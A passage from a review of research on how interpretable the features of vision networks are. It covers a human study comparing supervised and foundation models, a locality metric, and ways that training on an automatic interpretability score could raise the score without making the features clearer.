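Clicking a pixel of average value therefore always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicks score 0.25 on average below p_μ and 0.75 above it, or 0.75 − 0.5p_μ overall. This is 0.5 for a diffuse heatmap with p_μ = 0.5, but only 0.3 for a concentrated one with p_μ = 0.9. Treating 0.5 as chance for both makes local features look slightly worse, so it can't explain their advantage.

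The table gives median scores, with localisability multiplied by 100. Plausibility measures how well a description fits the photographs that activate the feature, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions are.

| Network | Localisability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
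| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The supervised ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on all three measures. This agrees with Bau and colleagues' earlier finding that networks trained without labels had fewer object detectors. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest localisability and agreement, so their confidence was no guide to either. The comparison may favour supervised networks, however, because Colin and colleagues chose features for their importance in ImageNet classification, and a network trained on labels is likely to organise such features around things people have names for.

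To measure locality, they applied the Hoyer metric to the heatmaps:

(√n − |x|₁/|x|₂) / (√n − 1)

Here x is the list of n heatmap values, |x|₁ is their sum, and |x|₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For four pixels, the metric is 1 if only one value is above zero, about 0.59 if two are equal and the other two are zero, and 0 if all four are equal. A network's average locality correlated strongly with its localisability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82).

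These correlations are high, but each comes from only six networks, and the main text reports 27 correlations between the networks' properties and the three scores. Six of the 27, including these three, were significant at the 5% level, which is more than chance would normally produce. The other three were for how closely a network's representation of broad similarities matches people's judgements, for example whether it represents a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. Networks with local features may therefore also have other properties that make them easier to understand.

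Another difficulty is that Colin and colleagues used the same type of heatmap to measure how local the features were and to determine the correct place to click. When they rescored the clicks with a different attribution method, the broad order of the networks stayed the same. But participants also saw heatmaps as part of the explanation, and a concentrated heatmap shows more precisely what matters. People may have done better with local features because the explanation was more informative, not because the features were simpler. The study also can't show whether the MACO images helped, because everyone saw them together with photographs and heatmaps.

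The link with locality also seems to conflict with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that concentrated activation doesn't reliably predict which units people understand. They studied individual neurons and channels, while Colin and colleagues studied sparse features and averaged them over whole networks, so both results could be correct. But if locality makes a feature clearer, we would expect some sign of it among the units of a single network too.

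Colin and colleagues find DINOv3 encouraging because its training objective promotes local features. It scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localisability, but the two networks also differ in other ways. CLIP, which the paper doesn't describe as having a locality objective, scored almost the same as DINOv3 (79.7 to 79.6), and the supervised ViT-B scored higher than both.

None of this tests what happens when training makes features more local. Someone could test that by training the same transformer on the same photographs with and without a locality term, then asking people to interpret both versions from synthesised images alone. Colin and colleagues also say direct experiments are needed to show whether locality objectives reduce a network's capability.

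### Training on an interpretability score

If locality and sparsity are only rough substitutes for what people understand, an alternative is to train on an automatic score that estimates human understanding, which Zimmermann and colleagues hoped their data would make possible. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a score in training an image classifier. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) comes close. It uses a training loss that includes a measure of how consistent a unit's meaning is, but the loss is for a sparse autoencoder attached to a network for handwritten digits. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) identifies which concept each unit represents as training progresses, and proposes a regulariser that makes these concepts more diverse in order to improve accuracy rather than interpretability.

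The scores themselves already exist. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, define one that doesn't require choosing a fixed number of top photographs. It is the average similarity between all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit:

score = Σ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ, over all pairs of different images n, m

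Here sₙₘ is the similarity of the two images, as measured by a separate vision network, and rₙₘ is larger when both images activate the unit more strongly. In the simplest version, rₙₘ is the product of the two activations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) shows that training can raise scores of this kind, again in sparse autoencoders and not in the networks they analyse. One regulariser raised the score of a single autoencoder unit from 0.528 to 0.865. The improvement mostly held when the researchers tested the autoencoders on photographs from a different collection.

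A classifier could raise such a score without becoming clearer. Suppose a unit responds with an activation of 1 to each of four photographs, two of cats and two of cars. The similarity is 0.8 between photographs of the same kind and 0.2 between a cat and a car, so the score is (2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2)/6 = 0.40. If training reduces the unit's response to cars from 1 to 0.1, the pair of cats gets a weight of 1, the pair of cars gets 0.01, and each mixed pair gets 0.1. The score rises to 0.63. But later layers can amplify the weaker response, so the network could still use the unit to detect cars. A visualisation would now probably show only a cat, which would be easier to recognise but would hide one of the unit's two functions.

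Training could also raise the average score by making difficult units inactive. If six units score 0.8 and four score 0.3, the average is 0.6. If the four become permanently inactive and are left out of the calculation, the average rises to 0.8, although the remaining units are no clearer. One of the two regularisers in *Beyond the Hard Budget* tended to produce more inactive units, though the more effective one tended to reduce their number. Similarly, training could fill a layer with many copies of a few clear units and move complicated processing to layers that the score doesn't cover. Dreyer and colleagues found both greater clarity and greater redundancy with dropout, which shows why a score needs to account for copies.

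Even a real improvement in these scores might not help feature visualisation, because the scores only measure how similar the activating photographs are. In the 101-component example, the photographs that activate the unit most would share the smooth pattern, so the unit would score highly, but its visualisation would still look mostly like static.

A researcher could include synthesised images in the score, for example by rewarding units whose visualisations resemble the photographs that activate them. But training on such a score would also reward any network that learned to treat photographs and synthesised images differently, like the GoogLeNet that Geirhos and colleagues modified to do so. To check for this, the researcher would have to test people's predictions on new photographs, including ones that activate the unit only moderately, without using the results in training.
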